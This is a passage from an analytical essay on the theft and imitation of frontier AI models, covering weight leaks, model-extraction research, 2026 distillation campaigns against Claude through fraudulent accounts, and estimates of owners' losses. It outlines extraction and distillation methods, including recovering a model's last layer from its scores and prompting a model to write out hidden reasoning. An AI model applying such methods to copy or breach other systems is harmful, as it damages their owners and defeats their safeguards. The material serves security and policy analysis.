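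A thief might learn some of the owner's methods from a stolen model. Banerjee suggests that if the developer trained the model on internal documents, a thief could get the secrets by asking it for them. A reader of Banerjee's post doubted that developers train models on such material, or that a thief could extract it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take the possibility seriously enough to recommend controls on using secret methods as training data, at the second of their five levels. They also note that the weights themselves can reveal some of the innovations that went into them.

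Banerjee thinks a thief who gets as far as the weights is likely to have picked up much of the know-how on the way, and the second RAND study gives reasons to agree. It lists 44 ways to steal know-how, six of which are new since the study of weights. The study's 20 experts were most worried about people, such as employees who talk too freely at conferences or are open to bribes. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former staff. Their ratings are judgements, and no one has counted how often each method works, but the case of Linwei Ding, the Google insider, fits them.

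### Leaks and break-ins so far

Two well-known language models have leaked, and in both cases the owner had already given copies to outsiders. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, and sent the files to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a public download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, without much effect. It wasn't selling LLaMA, so it lost no customers to the leak. In July it released the successor, Llama 2, which anyone could download and use for most commercial purposes.

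In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral AI's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model that the company had built on Llama 2. Within a month Mistral launched a stronger model, Mistral Large, and announced a partnership with Microsoft. RAND cites this leak and another as irreversible, but considers it debatable whether both leaked models were among the best of their day.

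Meta and Mistral both carried on apparently unharmed, but Meta gave its model away and Mistral's was out of date. Their cases are therefore little guide to what a company like OpenAI or Anthropic would lose if its best model leaked.

The International AI Safety Report, a review by an international panel of experts, found no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. Faisal's account of the security reviews a year later warns of the consequences a theft could have but mentions no actual theft. In the known break-ins at developers, intruders took other things. The intruder in OpenAI's staff forum in 2023 took details from discussions, and TeamPCP took source code from Mistral in May 2026.

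Another break-in at OpenAI became public in September 2026. According to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, got in with the help of Claude. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, describes their effort as part of a bug-hunting programme, the kind that RAND recommends at SL2. An intruder who gets into a company's systems still has much to do before getting several terabytes of weights out.

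The Hacktron case casts some doubt on RAND's table. RAND estimated in 2024 how many skilled people each kind of operation needs, and a model that does part of their work should reduce that number. Banerjee thinks it possible, though very unlikely, that such help will let much weaker attackers steal weights, and worries more about states.

The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in a software update that 18,000 organisations installed, then went after more than 200 of them. According to Nevo, the hackers went unnoticed for about 14 months, and their targets included Microsoft and the Pentagon. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

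Banerjee suggests training a model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase. The developer could then identify a stolen copy by trying the passphrase on any suspicious chatbot. This works if the thief offers the model to the public or posts the file online, but not if a ministry runs the model on its own 160 chips and lets nobody else use it.

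## Imitating a model through its answers

A thief who cannot get a model's file can still buy its answers and train another model on them. Anyone with an API account can do this, and so can a company that the provider has barred, if it hides its identity. The questions and answers may cost no more than a few million dollars even when the original model cost hundreds of millions, but the buyer gets an imitation whose quality depends heavily on what else the buyer has.

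### How a student learns from a teacher

Engineers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. The student usually starts as a working language model that the imitator has pre-trained or downloaded. The imitator sends the teacher a question and saves the answer. The training program then runs both through the student, one token at a time. At each step the student gives every possible next token a probability, and the program looks up the probability of the token that the teacher wrote. The student's error on that token, known as the loss, is

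loss = −ln(probability of the teacher's token)

Suppose the question is why a pump housing cracked, and the teacher's answer begins "It cooled too quickly". After the words "It cooled too", the student assigns "quickly" a probability of 2%, so the loss is 3.9. The program adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the loss. Once training on enough such answers has raised the probability of "quickly" to 60%, the loss is 0.5.

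The student would learn faster if it could see the teacher's own probabilities, say 70% for "quickly" and 25% for "fast", because a single written word shows only one of the teacher's options. Distillation originally meant matching those probabilities. Providers seldom reveal them in full, so Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, prefers to call today's practice training on synthetic data in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

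A student model learns more from answers that include the reasoning behind them. Many American developers therefore hide their models' reasoning, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). An imitator can also have the teacher remove errors from the student's training data or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. A simple program can grade arithmetic, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether a student has translated a large codebase into another programming language without breaking anything.

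### Good imitations and exact copies

An imitator's motive determines whether it should care more about accuracy (being right) or fidelity (agreeing with the original, mistakes included). *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) distinguishes a thief who wants to stop paying for the API from an attacker studying the model for weaknesses. The thief wants accuracy and would prefer a copy that avoids some of the original's mistakes. An attacker such as the dishonest supplier of castings in the first section needs fidelity, because it is looking for those mistakes.

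A copy with perfect fidelity gives the same output as the original for every possible input. Jagielski and Papernot tested whether an imitator could train such a copy. They ran the owner's training program twice, assuming the best case, in which the imitator knows the owner's data, architecture and training method. The two models still differed, because the program starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, and the chips' arithmetic varies slightly between runs.

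To get an exact copy, the attacker has to calculate the weights. This is possible for some small networks whose internal units output zero until their input passes a threshold and then rise in a straight line. If the attacker changes the input gradually, the network's output also follows a straight line until a unit switches on and the line bends. If the slope goes from 1 to 5 at the bend, that unit adds 4 to the slope. By measuring this change for each input, the attacker can work out the unit's weights, then move on to the next unit. Earlier researchers had shown that this works with perfectly precise numbers. Jagielski, Papernot and their co-authors made it work for two-layer networks with the rounded numbers that computers use, and some of them later extended it to deeper networks. The attacker can't measure these slopes on a chatbot that returns only words.

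### What the experiments recovered, and for how much

The first well-known attack on commercial services calculated a model's parameters from its answers. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues attacked models that customers had trained on the services of Amazon and BigML. One type, logistic regression, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and turns the sum into a probability p. The services returned p, and ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) equals the sum. A model with two inputs has three unknowns, the two weights and the constant, so three questions are enough. If the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) return probabilities of 0.50, 0.73 and 0.12, the constant is 0 and the weights are about 1 and −2. The researchers needed 650 questions to copy a model on Amazon that recognised handwritten digits, which cost 6.5 cents at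 Amazon's price of $0.10 per 1,000 predictions.

Language models have far too many weights to recover exactly from their answers, so Krishna, Tomar and colleagues trained "student" models to imitate the answers instead. In *Thieves on Sesame Street!* (2020), they attacked models that judged the tone of a review or answered questions about a passage. Many of their queries were random strings of words, yet for a few hundred dollars they got students only slightly worse than the originals. However, the students didn't have to learn English from scratch, because they were built on a public language model that had already learned it.

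*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) returned to calculating a model's parameters from its answers. A language model's last layer turns a list of internal numbers into a score for each of tens of thousands of tokens. If the list has 1,024 numbers, the scores can vary in only 1,024 independent ways, however many tokens there are. The researchers collected scores for more than that many prompts and counted the independent ways they varied, which gave them the length of the list, known as the model's width. They found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two older OpenAI models and recovered the last layer of each (apart from an unknown rotation) for less than $20. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. The attack recovered only one of a model's many layers, which can't run as a chatbot on its own.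 OpenAI then restricted the API features they had used.

Companies and hobbyists fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and announced that these models had nearly caught up with it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitations' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning, the imitations closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the imitation data covered well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but still got facts wrong. Using a larger base model helped much more than training on more answers.

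That result now looks weaker for reasoning. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its R1 model. A student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on a hard American mathematics competition, while the same base model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning instead. R1's students started from better base models than the students of 2023 and were trained on much more data, which showed every step of the solutions rather than mostly short finished answers.

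Alibaba's Qwen team then reported that letting the student answer first and having the teacher correct it raised a small model's score on the same competition from 55.0% to 74.4%, using about a tenth of the computing that reinforcement learning needed. DeepSeek and Alibaba owned the teachers in these experiments and could see their full reasoning or probabilities. An outsider has to trick a rival's model into showing its reasoning, or ask it to grade the student's answers instead.

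### When the imitator needs good data anyway

Cheap answers are useful to an imitator only if it has worthwhile questions to ask. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) gave an attacker a random part of the original model's training data and let it use the model only to label that data. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

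| Share of the training data the attacker holds | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| The original model | 95.54% | 83.64% |

The attacker's model performed well, but a model trained on the true labels, without using the original, performed about as well. When the original returned probabilities instead of only a label, the copy's accuracy rose by about four percentage points if the attacker had little data, and hardly at all if it had more. An attacker with no suitable data can use artificial images, but must ask the original far more questions. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the attacker mostly saves on labelling, which is often cheap, and that researchers exaggerate the practical threat.

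Suppose the pump firm charged two cents for its detector to judge a photograph. A rival with 50,000 photographs could have them labelled for $1,000 instead of the $100,000 that the inspectors cost. It would still have to pay for engineers and computing, so it would save about a quarter of the $400,000. A rival without photographs of cracked housings would save almost nothing, since it might need years to collect them.

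The finding is less reassuring for a language model, where the "label" is a long worked answer, perhaps a whole program, that an expert might need hours to write. The imitator can also ask the teacher to invent the questions. Shafran and colleagues treat inputs and labels as cheap or already in hand, but here both can be expensive, and the teacher supplies both.

### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), three Chinese developers still had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, mostly about coding and using software tools. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, accounted for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for just over 150,000.

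The companies bought access from resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and to grade answers against a list of criteria. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

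Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and signs of the infrastructure behind them. In some cases, industry partners had seen the same activity on their own platforms. The metadata led Anthropic to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Outsiders can't check these claims, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in them. But in the same month OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, as Just Security recounts, and Google reported attempts to extract Gemini's reasoning without naming those responsible. None of the three companies Anthropic named had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

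Anthropic made a larger accusation in June, in a letter to two senators. It said operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts to conduct more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. Alibaba did not immediately respond, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model to make Kimi K3. Researchers quoted by the South China Morning Post objected that the evidence was lacking, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). A Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a Guinness record by training a frontier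 model in 15 days (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). But eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that Fable 5 came under restrictions on 12 June, so it existed before then, and Moonshot may have had several weeks. That is too short to build a frontier model from nothing, but it could be long enough to add a rival's answers in the last stage of training.

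The joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI followed on 8 September and accused StepFun and Z.AI as well as the four companies above. It described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies allege that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, and that Moonshot alone distilled 18 American models.

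In their advisory, the agencies call DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies offer no cost accounting of their own. Several of the models listed as DeepSeek's targets, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, also came out after the original V3 and R1, so their answers can only have gone into later versions.

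None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment for *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, told the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own technological strength, according to the Associated Press' *China hits back at U.S. claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, for the state-run Global Times, that the Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures.

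The ministry had a point about American companies. In a letter published in July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face called distillation essential for improving models and asked policymakers not to confuse it with unauthorised copying. In August Meta released the model Muse Glimmer and openly described how it had used distillation to train it, according to Caixin's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). The dispute is about permission, since authorised and unauthorised distillation use the same method. Kratsios also defends ordinary distillation, and objects to covert campaigns on an industrial scale (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)).

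### The price of a campaign

Lambert put the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges at 150 to 400 billion tokens in total, on the assumption that each exchange used 10,000 to 25,000. At the time, Anthropic's list price for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its mid-range model, was $15 per million tokens of output. At that price the two campaigns would have cost $2.25 million to $6 million. The same assumptions give a price for each company:

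| Company | Exchanges | Tokens | Price at $15 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.75 billion | $22,500 to $56,000 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | $510,000 to $1.3 million |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | $2.0 million to $4.9 million |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 to 720 billion | $4.3 million to $10.8 million |

Using Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model released in February 2026 that cost $25 per million output tokens, would raise Lambert's total to between $3.75 million and $10 million. Anthropic charged only $3 per million input tokens for Sonnet, so if half of the tokens were input, Lambert's total would instead fall to between $1.35 million and $3.6 million. *So you want to steal a model?*, a blog post by zeetwii, estimates $30,000 for DeepSeek, $680,000 for Moonshot and $2.6 million for MiniMax, or 20 cents an exchange.

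The length of an exchange affects the prices more than any of this, and Lambert's range for it is a guess. If each exchange were 1,000 tokens long, every price in the table would fall by at least 90%.

The companies probably paid less than the list price. According to the advisory, resellers in China's grey market, known as transfer stations, offer access at a fraction of the official price. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, reports that the agencies also accuse the companies of buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. A subscription has a flat fee, so the more a team uses it, the less each token costs.

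The imitator then has to train the student, which takes about six operations per weight for each token. That is three times as many as inference, because the program has to calculate adjustments to the weights as well as the answer. A student that uses 100 billion weights per token would need 2.4 × 10^23 operations to go through 400 billion tokens once. On the H800 chips of the earlier sections, at 35% utilisation and $2 an hour, that takes about 193,000 chip-hours and costs $385,000, about one-fifteenth of the cost of the answers.

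Somebody who starts from a free open-weight model could run a campaign of this size for about $6.4 million, at the top of Lambert's range and at Sonnet's price. If the imitator first trained its own base model for the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final run, the total would be $12 million. Both sums leave out salaries, failed experiments and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can be expensive because the student has to generate its own attempts, and Interconnects stresses that another model's answers can't replace them. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year, so the Claude answers in the table would have added between 1% and 4% to its bill.

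At these prices, the data at issue in the agencies' complaint about V3 would have added little to its cost. Ten billion tokens at $15 per million cost $150,000, which would raise DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure by less than 3%. That figure is badly misleading only if the "true cost" of the data includes what American companies spent on building the teachers. An imitator avoids that cost but doesn't get everything the money bought.

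### How much distillation contributes

CNAS argues that the campaigns must work, because capable companies in a cutthroat market would otherwise be making "a remarkable strategic error" by investing in them. The inference is sound, but the campaigns cost too little for it to show that the benefit was large. MiniMax would have had reason to spend $5 million on answers that improved its models only modestly. The spending suggests that the companies expected gains worth more than a few million dollars, which is consistent with distillation being either a useful supplement or the core of their strategy.

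CNAS offers three more kinds of evidence. First, a researcher at Fudan University has said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation is widespread. Second, Epoch AI found that distillation meaningfully improved the scores of some publicly available models on specific benchmarks. Third, CNAS notes that China has few companies that sell expert-written training data, so its developers may be getting such data from American models. Epoch AI's measurements are the strongest of this evidence and are consistent with DeepSeek's results for R1's students. But they cover only some public models and specific benchmarks, so they can't show how much of Kimi K3 or MiniMax's M2 came from Claude.

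The quantity of data is also suggestive. Epoch estimates that R1's fine-tuning data came to 6.4 billion tokens. A third of Lambert's totals for the tokens taken from Claude would be 50 to 133 billion, or 8 to 21 times as much. That is about one order of magnitude more, though CNAS says a third would exceed R1's data "by orders of magnitude". The companies also did not take equal shares, and DeepSeek's exchanges come to less than 4 billion tokens, fewer than the R1 dataset contains.

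Lambert expected DeepSeek's use of Claude to have a negligible effect on its next model, but thought the larger campaigns could meaningfully improve a model's refinement. His own team's Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens of fine-tuning data, and he considered ten times as much very reasonable. He still doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' abilities. Adding a teacher's answers to the training data sometimes makes a student model worse, and researchers don't fully understand why. Working out which answers help is a research problem.

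Distillation also lets a company short of chips use somebody else's. CNAS counts this among the main benefits, but for the campaigns on Claude it looks small. By the estimates in the previous section, one chip can generate about 495 tokens a second, so 400 billion tokens would take about 225,000 chip-hours, worth $450,000. Even if that is too low by a factor of ten, it is less than 1% of the 401 million chip-hours used in the hypothetical frontier run. The imitator could rent chips to replace that computing, but they would not give it a model whose answers are as good as Claude's.

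Measuring the effect of distillation directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled answers and once without. CNAS concedes that nobody outside the companies has the base model, the training data or the full set of answers, and that the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding and science than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. This could be because coding and science are easier to extract through distillation, or because the Chinese companies chose to spend scarce resources on the skills that customers pay for.

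The lag between the two countries' models is ambiguous in the same way. DeepSeek's report on its V4 model puts the model three to six months behind the frontier, according to Lawfare. A company that learned mainly from its rivals' answers would trail them by about that long, because their models have to exist first, but so would a company that did all its own research with fewer chips. Distilled models don't always stay behind, though. Lambert points out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, and he credits much of that to distillation from unreleased versions of Opus.

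## How the owner loses money

The owner of a stolen frontier model can go on selling it but has lost its exclusivity. The price of that exclusivity is the difference between what the owner would have earned with its lead and what it earns against a copy:

loss = months of lead left × (monthly profit without a copy − monthly profit with one)

The lead ends when a competitor would have had an equally good model anyway. Profit here means sales minus the cost of serving customers, which is mostly inference. It excludes research, because the owner paid for that before the theft. A company can therefore lose profit in this sense even if its accounts show a loss. OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026). Losing any customer who paid more than they cost to serve would increase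 that loss.

### The loss from a six-month lead

Suppose a model brings in $1 billion a month and costs $500 million a month to serve, and its owner has a six-month lead when a copy appears. The copy takes 10% of the customers, and the owner cuts its price by 5% to keep the rest. Sales fall to $855 million, which is 90% of the customers at 95% of the price, and the cost of serving them falls to $450 million. Monthly profit drops by $95 million, from $500 million to $405 million, which adds up to $570 million over the six months.

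That is less than the $802 million training run in the earlier example, and about 7% of the $8.4 billion that its developer may have spent on research compute that year. The result depends heavily on the length of the lead and on how many customers leave. This table keeps the price cut at 5% and gives the losses in millions of dollars:

| Customers lost | Loss per month | Two-month lead | Six-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
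|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 59 | 118 | 354 | 708 |
| 10% | 95 | 190 | 570 | 1,140 |
| 30% | 185 | 370 | 1,110 | 2,220 |
| 50% | 275 | 550 | 1,650 | 3,300 |

If the lead is six months, the owner loses more than the training run cost once the copy takes about 19% of the customers. Losing every customer for those six months would cost the owner $3 billion, so the lead would have to be at least almost 17 months for the loss to reach $8.4 billion.

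The owner loses more money by cutting its price than by losing the same percentage of customers, because it saves the cost of serving customers who leave. If it cuts its price by 10% and keeps everyone, it loses $100 million a month. If 10% of its customers leave, it loses the same revenue but saves $50 million in serving costs, so its net loss is $50 million a month.

These sums assume that the owner can stop paying for chips it no longer needs. Anthropic might not be able to, because it has long-term purchase commitments and leases. An owner that had to keep paying for the idle chips would lose $145 million a month instead of $95 million. But an owner with too few chips to meet demand could give the freed capacity to other customers and might lose nothing. Anthropic may have been in that position in the third quarter, when it bought compute on expensive short-term contracts.

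The example also holds sales steady, which is unrealistic for a leading developer. Anthropic's revenue grew by around 47% from the second quarter to the third. If the model's sales grew that fast and the copy took the same share of them, the six-month loss would be about $805 million, almost exactly the cost of the training run.

### How long a lead lasts

Open-weight models are a good guide to how long a lead lasts, because once one matches a closed model, anybody can run something as good without stealing it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the first day customers could use a closed model with a given score to the day the weights of an open model with the same score became public. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag had grown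 to 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier open-weight flagships were two to six months behind when they came out.

Other studies find longer lags. Epoch AI measured an average of four months on its general index from January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also for Epoch, puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are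 secret.

At $95 million a month, each estimate gives a different loss in the example:

| Estimate | What the tests cover | Lag in months | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | general ability | 2 | $200 million |
| Epoch AI | general ability | 4 | $380 million |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | various skills | 4 to 6 | $380 to $570 million |
| AISI | hacking | 4 to 7 | $380 to $665 million |
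| Barry | hacking | 6 to 7 | $570 to $665 million |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | various skills | 8 to 10 | $760 to $950 million |

Only the private tests suggest a lead long enough for the loss to exceed the cost of the training run. They may be the better guide to what customers notice, because a developer can't tune its model to questions it has never seen.

The choice of test can change how far behind the closed frontier even a single open model appears to be. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind, counting from the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2024. But in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, no open model matches GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

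These lags may overstate how long an owner is alone, because they leave out closed rivals. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model a score of 55 when it appeared in October. Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, while Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all had 53. With that much competition, one more seller of a similar model makes less difference. The lags could also understate the lead. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, and a thief who took one of those would have more time to use it.

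The owner's next release also makes a stolen file less valuable. By the dates in Raschka's comparison, Anthropic followed Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after 84 days. A thief who took Fable 5 on its first day and needed a month to get it running would have had less than two months to use it before Anthropic's customers had a better model.

### Customers and prices

Anthropic is far bigger than the company in the example. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025 (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). About $17 billion of the 2026 revenue came in the third quarter, when OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* explains that the two companies' figures aren't fully comparable because,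 when a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its share.

Anthropic's revenue averaged about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter. Epoch AI reports a gross margin (what remains after inference costs) of 40% for 2025. If copies took a tenth of all Anthropic's customers and forced a 5% price cut on the rest, the company would lose about $480 million a month at that margin. Over the 64 days that Fable 5.1 stayed ahead of open-weight models, the loss would total $1 billion, about a tenth of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Over seven months, it would total $3.4 billion. Both sums are probably too high for the theft of a single model, since Anthropic sells several.

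Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have earned without Chinese competition, but some figures give an idea of how many customers a cheap near-equivalent attracts. On OpenRouter, which gives programmers access to many companies' models, Chinese models' share rose from around 20% in June 2025 to 48% a year later, according to Bloomberg figures in Evli's *Do Chinese AI models threaten Anthropic*. Losing customers on that scale would be ruinous in the example. But Anthropic's revenue grew more than thirteenfold over roughly the same period, and in October Epoch AI put the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. Programmers on OpenRouter can easily switch models, so they probably care more about price than a bank with a yearly contract does.

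Even with the 10%, the owner's loss is hard to estimate. Much of it comes from customers in China, whom Anthropic doesn't serve. But Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, so a customer outside China who pays a Chinese company $1 might have paid an American one $2 for the same work.

Interconnects explains that many people still pay for the most capable model, even though the cost of a given task falls steeply once an open model can do it. So a copy lowers prices most for work that the copied model already does well, and the owner loses less if its newer models can do things the copy can't. In the example, an owner that halved its price to match a competitor would have no profit left.

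OpenAI has recently won back ground with new models and what The Straits Times calls "aggressive price cuts". Its GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The cuts can't be blamed on Chinese imitators alone, because OpenAI was also trying to catch up with Anthropic.

### Whether a thief could sell the model

A stolen model can take customers from its owner only if someone sells access to it. Banerjee doubts that a thief has the chips and scale to do this profitably, but makes an exception for an unreleased model that offers the best performance for its price. Even then, Banerjee expects the owner to release its best model and win the customers back, unless corporate bureaucracy slows it down.

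The shortage of chips is an obstacle for the thief. To take a tenth of the example's sales at $10 per million tokens, the thief would have to produce 10 trillion tokens a month. By the estimates in the section on running a copy, that takes about 16,000 chips, or 52,000 for the inefficient thief described there. A large cloud company could get that many, but a criminal gang couldn't.

The argument about price is weaker. In the example, the owner spends 50 cents to serve each dollar of sales. A thief half as efficient would spend a dollar, so it could match the owner's price and break even, with no research to pay for. The owner could drive it out by charging less, but a price cut applies to every customer. A 20% cut would cost the owner $200 million a month even if nobody left, more than twice the $95 million it loses by tolerating the copy.

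A low-cost imitator with a large home market is in a better position than Banerjee's thief. Moonshot's sales in China cost Anthropic nothing, but they help pay for Kimi, which Moonshot also sells abroad in dollars. Because Moonshot has published Kimi's weights, other companies can run the model on their own chips and sell access to it, so Moonshot doesn't need enough chips to serve the whole world.

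Someone could also get around the shortage by posting a stolen file online, but reputable companies probably wouldn't host a model they knew was stolen. The owner can therefore lose more customers to an imitation than to theft of the weights, even if the imitation is a worse model. People still dispute how much of Kimi's quality comes from Claude's answers, and Anthropic can blame distillation only for the customers it loses because of that part.

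A state that keeps the model to itself costs the owner very little in sales. The ministry in the earlier example used a billion tokens a day. At $10 per million tokens, the ministry would have paid $3.65 million a year, and the owner would have made about $1.8 million of that in profit at a 50% margin. If the ministry is in a country where the owner doesn't do business, the owner loses no sales.

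### The return on the next model

A developer that expects its models to be copied will also expect to earn less from the next one. Suppose it is considering spending $2.5 billion on a model that would earn $500 million a month for six months, until rivals caught up and competed the profit away. The model would be worth building because it would bring in $3 billion. If the developer were certain that someone would copy it at once, as in the first example, it would expect only $2.43 billion and would do better to drop the project. If theft were possible but not certain, the developer would still go ahead as long as it put the chance below about 88%, because the expected loss from theft would be smaller than the $500 million profit it would make without theft. The risk of theft therefore stops only projects that were barely worthwhile or whose models the developer is almost sure will be stolen.

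In the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned that copying and distillation could make its products less distinctive and let competitors launch their own at lower cost, according to Zhou's summary in *The China Clause* (2026). The company also described its weights as high-value targets for state espionage.

The prospectus also suggests a loss that the formula leaves out. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's core plan is for its AI to help build better AI, and that the company says it will lose to its rivals if this fails. A competitor with a stolen copy could use it for the same research. The owner might then lose its lead with the next model, even if it had lost no customers for the present one.

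### The cost of responding

An owner that discovers a theft has to investigate it and tighten security. It also has to keep finding and banning the fraudulent accounts used for distillation, as Anthropic does. Security measures can also put off honest customers, for example by requiring them to prove their identity or hiding the model's reasoning from them.

It is unclear how much protection the money buys. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, notes that Moonshot released a much improved Kimi after Anthropic strengthened its defences, and sees this as evidence that Chinese models don't depend on distillation. But Moonshot might have found a way around the defences, or used answers it had collected earlier.

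Taking a model off the market can cost more than competing with a copy. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Zhou reports that the company suspended all customers' access to both models until the department lifted the restrictions. An owner might also suspend access after a theft if it feared that intruders were still in its systems. In the example, a week without sales would cost about $115 million in profit, compared with $95 million for a month of competition from the copy.

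### Investors

Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it priced its shares in November, and OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If a theft weakened investors' confidence and Anthropic's valuation fell by 1%, the fall would be $15 billion, 26 times the loss in the example. But a share price already reflects the profits that investors expect, so adding this fall to the lost profits would count part of the damage twice.

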